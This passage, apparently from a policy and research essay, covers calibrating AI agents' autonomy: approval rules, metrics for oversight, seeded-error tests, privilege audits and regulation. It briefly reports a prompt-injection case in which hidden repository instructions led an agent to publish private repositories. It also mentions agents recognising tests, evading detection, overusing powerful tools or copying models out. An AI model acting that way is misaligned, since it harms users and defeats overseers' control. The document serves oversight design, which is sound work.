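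A rule could require approval only for actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic's objection to approving every action applies much less to this rule. Few actions are irreversible, so an agent would ask rarely enough that its user might read the requests. But those actions are hard to recognise in advance, because a request that deletes a database can look much like one that deletes a test file.

### When a widening gap is safe

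The worry about unused autonomy is partly a worry about growth, since agents keep improving while permissions stay the same. Sienicki and Sienicki examine a related gap, which they write as

G = C_AI − C_control

C_AI is what AI systems can do that has serious consequences, and C_control is the ability of people, institutions and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt them. A widening gap between the two doesn't by itself show that control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may have room to spare. A gap that stays the same may also have been unsafe all along.

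They don't claim to have a common scale for both quantities, but a narrow case shows what they mean. Suppose a company's agents propose 100 risky actions a day and its staff can properly check 500. A year later, the agents propose 200 and the staff can check 550. The gap, measured as actions minus checks, has widened from −400 to −350, but every action still gets a proper check. At a second company, the number of risky actions rises from 600 to 640 a day and the number of checks staff can do rises from 550 to 600. The gap has narrowed from 50 to 40, but 40 risky actions a day still go unchecked.

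So the danger depends on whether the deployer could control the agents after a release, and growth in unused autonomy alone isn't enough to show danger. The first company's agents take 200 risky actions a day, and its staff can handle another 350. If a release raises the total to 2,000, the staff will miss 1,450 a day, even though they had capacity to spare the day before.

The paper gives no measurements, so it can't settle whether control is adequate anywhere, but it does identify a case where holding back is clearly useful. If an agent changes every month and the deployer needs three months to test each change, the safeguards will usually be out of date. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the deployer can postpone a change until its safeguards are ready. This delay improves control, unlike an approval rule that remains because nobody has reviewed it.

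### Software, infrastructure and AI laboratories

Bengio and colleagues name three features of a deployment that affect how bad a loss of control could be: how critical the systems around the agent are, what the agent can reach, and which actions it may take. They also help us judge whether holding autonomy back or granting too much is the worse mistake in a given deployment.

In routine software work, holding autonomy back is often a worse mistake than granting too much. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, and that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Over those 20 hours, a programmer who answers 30 approval prompts an hour, at ten seconds each, spends 100 minutes on them. When the agent works on a separate copy of the code, most of that time adds very little safety, because tests catch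 many of the agent's errors and the programmer can discard the rest. Granting too much becomes the greater risk once the same agent can reach customers' data.

The risks are very different in critical infrastructure. If an agent controlled part of a power grid where a serious error cost $50 million and a review cost $20, even the break-even rule, which ignores deaths and other losses that money can't cover, would require fewer than one serious error in 2.5 million actions. To show this with 95% confidence, the operator would need about 7.5 million actions without a serious error, which would take over 20 years at 1,000 a day. The agent would change before the testing was finished, so no operator could justify that much autonomy through testing alone.

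Failures in infrastructure can also spread, and Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish two ways this happens. Two water companies might use the same agent, which misreads the same new sensor at both, or a power failure might stop the pumps at a water company that uses no agent. The first kind depends on how many operators share a system, so a simultaneous release is especially dangerous in infrastructure.

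Restrictions can also do harm, for example if an overloaded power line fails while the agent waits for approval. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that approval rules have to allow for urgency. An operator could approve a few bounded emergency actions in advance, such as reducing the load on a line, and require a person's approval for everything else. In most other cases, granting too much autonomy is clearly the worse mistake.

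Agents doing research inside AI laboratories may have access to computing clusters, internal code and the models themselves. Bengio and colleagues list AI research alongside critical infrastructure as a sensitive setting. Unlike a customer-service chatbot, an agent with cloud access might be able to create new computing resources or copy a model out of the company. The laboratories also use models more capable than those available to the public, so outsiders are unlikely to notice problems early. OpenAI's agents still fail at many longer research tasks. The laboratories' own tests led to most of the break-ins disclosed in the summer of 2026.

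The benefits lost by restricting agents are also harder to judge. A laboratory that makes its research agents wait works more slowly, but the rest of the world may gain time to prepare. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20% that AI progress could soon fit six years' worth of advances into two. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions across many subjects, gave 8%. If research agents did speed up progress that much, people would have less time to improve safeguards, so a restriction that seems wasteful to the laboratory could benefit everyone else.

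A laboratory that restricts its agents' autonomy could lift those restrictions in a day, because it controls the models, the machines and the permissions, and it might do so if a rival seemed to be pulling ahead. Only a few companies are in this position, but each could put thousands of agents to work at once. Holding autonomy back is therefore safer if the laboratory uses the time to improve containment than if it only waits until it has a reason to move faster.

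### How unused autonomy becomes excess autonomy

Suppose a company lets its agent work unsupervised for up to 30 minutes, although the agent is reliable on jobs of up to two hours. The company has an hour and a half of unused autonomy. A competitor then announces that its own agents work alone all day, and the company raises its limit to eight hours, which gives it six hours of excess autonomy. Because it never allowed jobs longer than 30 minutes, it has no error rates from longer jobs to show that the limit should be two hours.

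A company that gives an agent only as much autonomy as its tests support can still give it too much, because errors can become more expensive when many companies loosen oversight at once. Suppose an agent gets 99.5% of jobs right, a review costs $20 and catches every error, and each uncaught error costs $2,000. The break-even success rate is 99%, so the company can reasonably drop the review. But the $2,000 figure depends on a specialist being able to restore lost data the same day. If thousands of companies drop their reviews in the same month and a shared fault appears, specialists will be busy for weeks. If the loss per error rises to $10,000, the break-even rate rises to 99.8%, and the agent now has excess autonomy even though neither it nor its settings have changed.

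Correcting excess autonomy can also bring back unused autonomy. After an accident, a frightened manager may restore every approval, including those for test repairs that the agent had handled well for a year. Programmers who remember working without the prompts may then start looking for ways around them.

A company that moves in steps has a better chance of stopping in time. It could go from 30 minutes to one hour, review the first 300 longer jobs, and continue only if the agent's errors stay acceptable. At 20 jobs a day, each step would take 15 working days. That may feel slow when a competitor seems far ahead, but the company would reach two hours within about six weeks, and the reviews at the next step would give it a chance to notice if it had gone too far.

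## How can each side of the gap be monitored?

A deployer that loosens an agent's limits in steps needs to know whether the next step is safe and whether the last one went too far. Ordinary records don't show either one well, so the deployer has to produce some of the evidence itself. People rarely report an agent that waits for approval it doesn't need, because nothing goes wrong, and if nobody checks the agent's work, there are no corrections to count.

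### Signs of unused autonomy

| Indicator | How to compute it | Change that should cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test with strong elicitation | Success rate on the deployer's own past jobs, using the best available tools and prompts | Success passes the break-even rate while permissions stay the same |
| Trial of wider permissions in an isolated copy | Success and damage without approvals, compared with the same jobs with approvals | Approvals make no difference in repeated trials |
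| Longest unsupervised runs | 99th or 99.9th percentile of time between human inputs | A jump within weeks, with no matching rise in tested success |
| Share of sessions on auto-approve | Auto-approve sessions divided by all sessions, for each task | A jump, or large differences between similar teams |
| Advance notice of changed defaults | Deployments still on the default, times the unsupervised work each would gain | A change that will reach many deployments before they have tested it |

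A capability test can understate an agent's ability if the harness is poor, or overstate it if the test is too generous. If an agent succeeds on 60% of attempts and the tester allows ten independent attempts at each job, it will succeed at least once 99.99% of the time, which is a poor guide to how a live agent will perform with one attempt. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI companies automate their own research, and several would suit an ordinary deployer. They warn that test tasks may have leaked into a model's training data, which is a good reason to test on private past jobs.

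A trial of wider permissions comes closest to measuring unused autonomy directly. A company could rerun 200 old jobs in a sealed copy of its systems, once with approvals and once without. If the agent gets 190 right with approvals and 188 without, the approvals raise its success rate by about one percentage point. But 200 jobs are too few to reveal rare, expensive mistakes. The agent may also behave differently if it recognises a test, and Chan and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly recognise tests.

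Run length is easy to record but hard to interpret. A team with 300 runs a month can't estimate a 99.9th percentile, because its estimate would just be the longest run. Anthropic also points out that subagents shorten a job by dividing it up and working in parallel. An agent could therefore gain autonomy while its longest runs get shorter.

The auto-approve share changes meaning whenever the vendor changes the default, so a deployer should then start a new series and separately count the users who chose the setting themselves. Advance notice would be better, so the deployer could ask for 30 days' notice in its contract and use that time to run the isolated trial.

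The deployer needs a list of what its agents may do now in order to know what a new default would change. Chan and colleagues suggest a list that includes the level of human approval each action requires and any notable exceptions. They worry most that the list will describe official policy while managers grant exceptions freely and approve requests without reading them.

### Signs of excess autonomy

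| Indicator | How to compute it | Change that should cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| Granted against used privileges | Privileges used in the past 90 days divided by privileges granted | A falling ratio, or any unused power to pay, publish or delete |
| Success on real tasks | Share of sampled work without a serious defect, for each level of review | Success falls below the break-even rate |
| Human corrections | Corrections per 100 jobs | A large move in either direction |
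| Irreversible actions | Number per week, and share of all actions | The number rises, or a new kind appears |
| Near misses and incidents | Number per 1,000 monitored jobs, by severity and by how they came to light | Greater severity, or more cases found by outsiders or by luck |

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example of a privilege audit. A user asks a coding assistant to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. The task needs two read-only tools, 5% of the roughly 40 that the assistant gets with a common type of access token. Sixteen of those tools can make changes, and the token covers every repository the user can reach. The paper also cites a vendor's analysis of several cloud platforms in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions.

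A simple ratio counts a tool that reads a file the same as one that overwrites it. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weighting permissions by power, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. If we treat the 16 as writing tools and the other 24 as reading tools, the assistant's permissions total 72 points, and it needs two of those points.

Use is an imperfect guide to need. An accounts clerk who approves large payments twice a year needs that power even if they don't use it during a 90-day audit. An agent may also use a power it doesn't need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios in which six of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool over 30% of the time.

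Checking permissions one at a time can also miss dangerous combinations. Parisel's *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes an agent that can't read sensitive data but can approve someone else's access to it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* mentions a reported case where hidden instructions in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. The agent needed only ordinary permissions to read public text, read private files and publish.

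*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends limiting privilege at several levels, including which tools the agent has, whether a step needs the tool, what amount or recipient the agent enters, how much data the tool returns and what the agent passes to subagents. It also recommends counting wrongly refused requests and the burden on users, because a company could otherwise get an excellent score by blocking nearly everything.

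To measure success on real tasks, Chan and colleagues propose that companies sample finished work and record who reviewed it, what defects it had, how serious they were and when someone found them. Comparing levels of review can mislead, because teams usually review their riskiest work most closely, so closely reviewed work may have more defects than work nobody reviewed. Recent work will also seem cleaner than older work, because people have had less time to find its defects.

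A success rate doesn't show how much supervision an agent needs, either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Presumably the second system's doubtful answers were easier to pick out.

The share of irreversible actions can fall while the danger grows. If an agent takes eight irreversible actions out of 1,000 in one week and 12 out of 3,000 the next, the share halves even though the number rises by half. Some irreversible actions may also be hard to recognize in the log, since a mouse click that looks trivial can confirm a destructive operation, as Chen and colleagues note.

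Chan and colleagues expect companies to miss some incidents because AI systems could try to evade detection, so a rise in the incident count after a company installs better monitoring may be a sign that the monitoring is working. Even when the count is zero, reviewers may be overloaded. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents can produce more work than people can properly check long before any failure gets through. Tracking the number of reviews per person per hour would give an earlier warning.

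### Fewer corrections, two explanations

Human corrections are the most ambiguous of these measures. Let e be the share of jobs with an error and c the share of errors the reviewer catches. The correction rate is then

e × c

Suppose an agent makes errors in 10% of jobs and its reviewer catches 80% of them, so the reviewer makes eight corrections per 100 jobs. A year later, the reviewer makes only four. If the agent has improved, its error rate e may have fallen to 5%, and one error per 100 jobs now gets through. If the reviewer is paying less attention, the catch rate c may have fallen to 40%, and six errors get through. Managers who see only the correction rate might extend the agent's autonomy in both cases.

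Asking reviewers whether they are paying attention isn't enough to establish that they are. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the visible checks didn't catch, and participants knew that those checks covered only basic functionality. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. When they missed it and rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement, they chose four or five out of five 79% of the time.

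The amount of activity didn't show who was checking properly either. Typing rates and cursor movements were about the same whether people caught the defect or missed it. Those who caught it spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading. They also took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it, but some of that difference must be time spent fixing the defect.

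A visible failure seemed to sharpen people's attention only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defective task came straight after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the laboratory tasks may not resemble real work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes this as a wider limitation, since most evidence on oversight comes from controlled studies of rather artificial checking tasks. Still, a company that measures attention in the week after an accident will probably overestimate how closely people normally check.

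### Seeded errors

To measure c, a deployer can plant known errors among the real work and count how many the reviewer catches. Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for years, using X-ray systems that insert images of guns, knives and bombs into pictures of passengers' bags and record whether the screener reports them.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these projections, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. A screener's score on the projected images predicted how well they did in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. About 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which here means that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and 30% from chance.

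That is enough for a rough indication, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person. By the standard formula they use, multiplying the number of projections by k changes a reliability r to

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Going from 0.7 to 0.8 therefore takes about 170 projections, and reaching 0.9 takes about 390. At the airport's target of one projection in roughly 34 bags, 390 projections would take more than 13,000 bags. A company with a few reviewers could probably measure the team's catch rate but shouldn't discipline anyone over an individual score.

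The same method works for agents if a missed planted error can't do harm, so the harness has to show the reviewer the planted command or payment and then discard it, whatever the reviewer decides. Suppose a team catches 20 of 50 planted errors and corrects four of the agent's own errors per 100 jobs. Its catch rate is about 40%, so the agent's error rate is about 4% divided by 0.4, or 10%. With only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 28% to 54%, which puts the error rate between roughly 7% and 14%.

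This calculation assumes that planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. In the Python study, the share of people who caught a defect ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a deployer could greatly raise or lower the catch rate by choosing which errors to plant. Airports have a similar problem, since some projected images look obviously artificial. The best source of planted errors is probably the agent's own past mistakes, with the details changed.

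Planting errors can also change how well people check, which is what it is meant to measure. People tend to miss very rare things, and screeners get immediate feedback on each projection, so the projections may keep them more alert. This is useful if the deployer plants errors all year, but a one-week test will only show how well people check during that week.

Seeded errors can also test automated reviewers. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checked financial briefs, some of which contained one wrong figure. It caught a third of the errors when it could look up only one line of the company's accounts, and all of them when it could look up nine. A deployer that saves money by allowing an automated reviewer fewer lookups may lower c without noticing.

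A deployer can check whether it is asking for too many approvals by comparing reviewers' catch rates at different workloads. Suppose an agent attempts ten harmful actions a day. One guard sends a reviewer 50 requests, including seven of the harmful ones, and the reviewer catches 80% of those seven, an average of 5.6. A stricter guard sends 200 requests, including all ten harmful ones, but the tired reviewer catches only 30%, an average of three. These numbers are invented, but *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that the effect is real and that requiring approval for everything is not the safest policy.

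### Blind review

Blind review measures the quality of the finished work, which seeded errors don't do because they test the reviewer. The deployer draws a random sample of completed jobs, including some that nobody checked at the time, and gives it to someone who doesn't know what the original reviewer decided. If the sample includes work by people as well as by the agent, with authorship hidden, the deployer can also compare their quality.

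The blind reviewer will miss errors too. To estimate how many, two people can check the same sample independently. Suppose one finds 12 errors and the other finds ten, with eight in common. The second reviewer caught two-thirds of the first reviewer's errors, so their ten are probably about two-thirds of the total. That makes about 15 errors, of which the two reviewers found 14. If both overlook the same subtle kind of error, the true total is higher.

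Some errors don't appear in an agent's output. For example, an agent may write a good report after reading files it shouldn't have read. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that checking outputs alone can't reliably catch agents' mistakes. The sample should therefore include the log of what the agent did. However, in user studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors in an agent's list of steps. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

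### A quarterly review

An online shop uses one agent to write product listings and pay refunds. A person approves every listing, but the agent pays refunds of up to $500 on its own. All the figures below are invented.

| Measure | Product listings | Refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs this quarter | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Corrections | 30, down from 90 last quarter | 6, all after complaints |
| Planted errors caught by reviewers | 80 of 100 | 40 of 50, in a two-week trial of review |
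| Errors found in blind review | 0 in 400 | 20 in 400 |
| Cost of one review | $2 | $3 |
| Average loss per error | $40 | $122 |

Corrections to listings have fallen by two-thirds, so the shop first checks whether its reviewers have stopped looking. They caught 82 of 100 planted errors last quarter and 80 this quarter, so the agent has probably improved. Thirty corrections at a catch rate of 80% imply about 38 errors, or 0.6% of listings. In a copy of the shop with approvals switched off, the agent got two of 300 listings wrong, or about 0.7%. Reviewing a listing is worth $2 only if the error rate is above 6.25%, so the shop has unused autonomy here.

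If the shop counts only complaints, the refund error rate appears to be just 0.3%. The rate found in blind review is 5%, because customers generally complain only when their refund is too small.

The shop then compares errors on large and small refunds. Of the 400 refunds in the sample, 100 were for more than $100, and these included 17 of the 20 errors, with an average loss of $140. Reviewing a large refund therefore saves 0.17 × 0.8 × $140, or about $19, for a $3 review. Errors on smaller refunds cost $20 on average, so reviewing one saves only about 16 cents. The agent has excess autonomy for large refunds but not for small ones.

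The shop makes three changes:

- The agent publishes listings without approval, and a person checks a random 5% afterwards. This avoids $12,000 of reviews a quarter, less $600 for the sample and about $1,200 for errors that reviewers would have caught. The software blocks any price far below cost, because 400 clean listings can't rule out one disastrous price.
- Refunds above $100 need a person's approval, and the payment system enforces the limit. The reviews cost about $1,500 a quarter and should prevent about $9,500 of losses. Reviewing all refunds would cost $6,000 and prevent only slightly more.
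- The agent loses most of its unused access. Its login has 24 permissions, and it used nine. The idle ones included deleting customer accounts and changing suppliers' bank details.

The shop also decides in advance to reverse the first change and restore approval if the next sample of 300 listings contains ten errors, which is about half the number at which review would pay for itself. Setting this limit now makes a bad result harder to explain away.

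### Who can see what

The shop could do all this because it had its own records. Other organisations see different parts of the picture.

| Organisation | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests to its own models from many customers | Which requests belong to one job, and what people check afterwards |
| Product maker | Whole sessions, approvals, interruptions and settings | What an error costs later, and access granted outside the product |
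| Deployer | Its agents' logins, finished work, corrections and losses | Failures at other deployers, and planned changes to defaults |
| Regulator | What companies must report, or what it can demand | Most routine use and most near misses |

In practice, deployers can often see less than the table indicates. Choi cites a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey in which only 22% of organisations applied access controls consistently and 79% said agents created access routes that were hard to monitor.

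For a model provider, the main difficulty is working out which requests belong to the same job. An agent might send 60 separate requests to a model during one job while its owner's software sends requests for 20 other jobs through the same account. The software may also shorten the history attached to each request to save money, and the requests need not include anything that links them. One request might involve reading customer records and another posting to a public website. Each looks ordinary on its own, but if a single agent made both within a minute, it may have leaked the records.

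The owner's software could attach the same random job number to every request in a job. The provider could then measure run lengths and spot dangerous combinations of requests without learning who the user was. But linked requests reveal more about a customer's business than separate ones, and the method fails when an agent switches providers during a job. Anthropic wants the industry to research privacy-preserving ways to link requests.

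Privacy rules also limit what providers can learn from the data they have. In its study of agent use, Anthropic couldn't inspect customers' data by hand, and its system dropped any group of activities that too few customers shared. This protects those customers, but a dangerous use confined to two companies wouldn't appear in the results. Because the study sampled individual tool calls, its results also give much more weight to agents that make thousands of small calls than to agents that make a few important ones.

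Inside a company, employees' privacy is at stake. Chan and colleagues expect staff to object to software that tracks how they spend their time, and reviewers may also object to planted errors. Reporting results only for the team as a whole would help.

### Reporting and audit duties

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied to developers of the most advanced models since January 2026. After a critical safety incident, a developer has 15 days to notify the state, according to CalMatters (2025). The deadline is 24 hours if the developer thinks people are in imminent danger of death or injury. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and each violation of it can cost up to $1 million.

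The duty most relevant to unused autonomy requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The state could learn something from them about research agents inside AI laboratories, where a sudden release of unused autonomy might do the most harm. But developers summarise their own assessments, and may leave out how often their agents work without approval.

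The public will see little of this reporting, because *SB 53* exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, according to its legislative summary. The statute, as published by Counsel Stack, lets the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or state agencies, after strongly considering trade secrets and security. The Office of Emergency Services must also report to the Legislature every year from 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Other deployers might learn about a shared fault from that annual report, but possibly a year late.

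SB 53 also misses most excess autonomy because it addresses harm on a much larger scale. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The deletion of PocketOS's database caused far less damage than that, and PocketOS deploys AI rather than developing frontier models. The law would not cover the online shop's refund errors, its correction rate or its agent's idle permissions either.

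*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), a paper on agents in regulated finance, quotes two duties that Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act places on deployers of high-risk systems. Deployers must take measures to use a system according to its instructions, and must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". An audit described in the paper found that an agent for customer identity checks could use tools that no individual check required. Under the paper's interpretation, such access breaches Article 26 even if no one misuses it. If regulators agree, deployers would have a strong reason to compare the privileges they grant an agent with those it uses. But the duties apply only to high-risk systems, and The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028.

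Requiring a competent overseer also doesn't show that the overseer catches faulty outputs. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts two ways an auditor could check. With a checklist, the auditor checks whether the overseer has had training and whether there is a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers monitor a system for a set time, and the auditor measures whether they detect faulty outputs and step in. The empirical test is much more informative, but it takes expertise that many auditors lack. Regulators can require something like it, as in aviation, where EU rules prescribe extra training for screeners who miss too many projected threats.

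Chan and colleagues propose that governments set up confidential reporting of more routine data, such as how companies use AI in high-stakes decisions and how often AI systems try to subvert their work. They suggest governments could publish industry-wide totals, which would reveal less about any one company. Their proposals concern AI research, so data from ordinary deployers would need a separate scheme.

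None of these provisions clearly requires advance notice of a changed default. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the California Legislature's analysis, but a vendor might switch a million users to auto-approve without changing the model.
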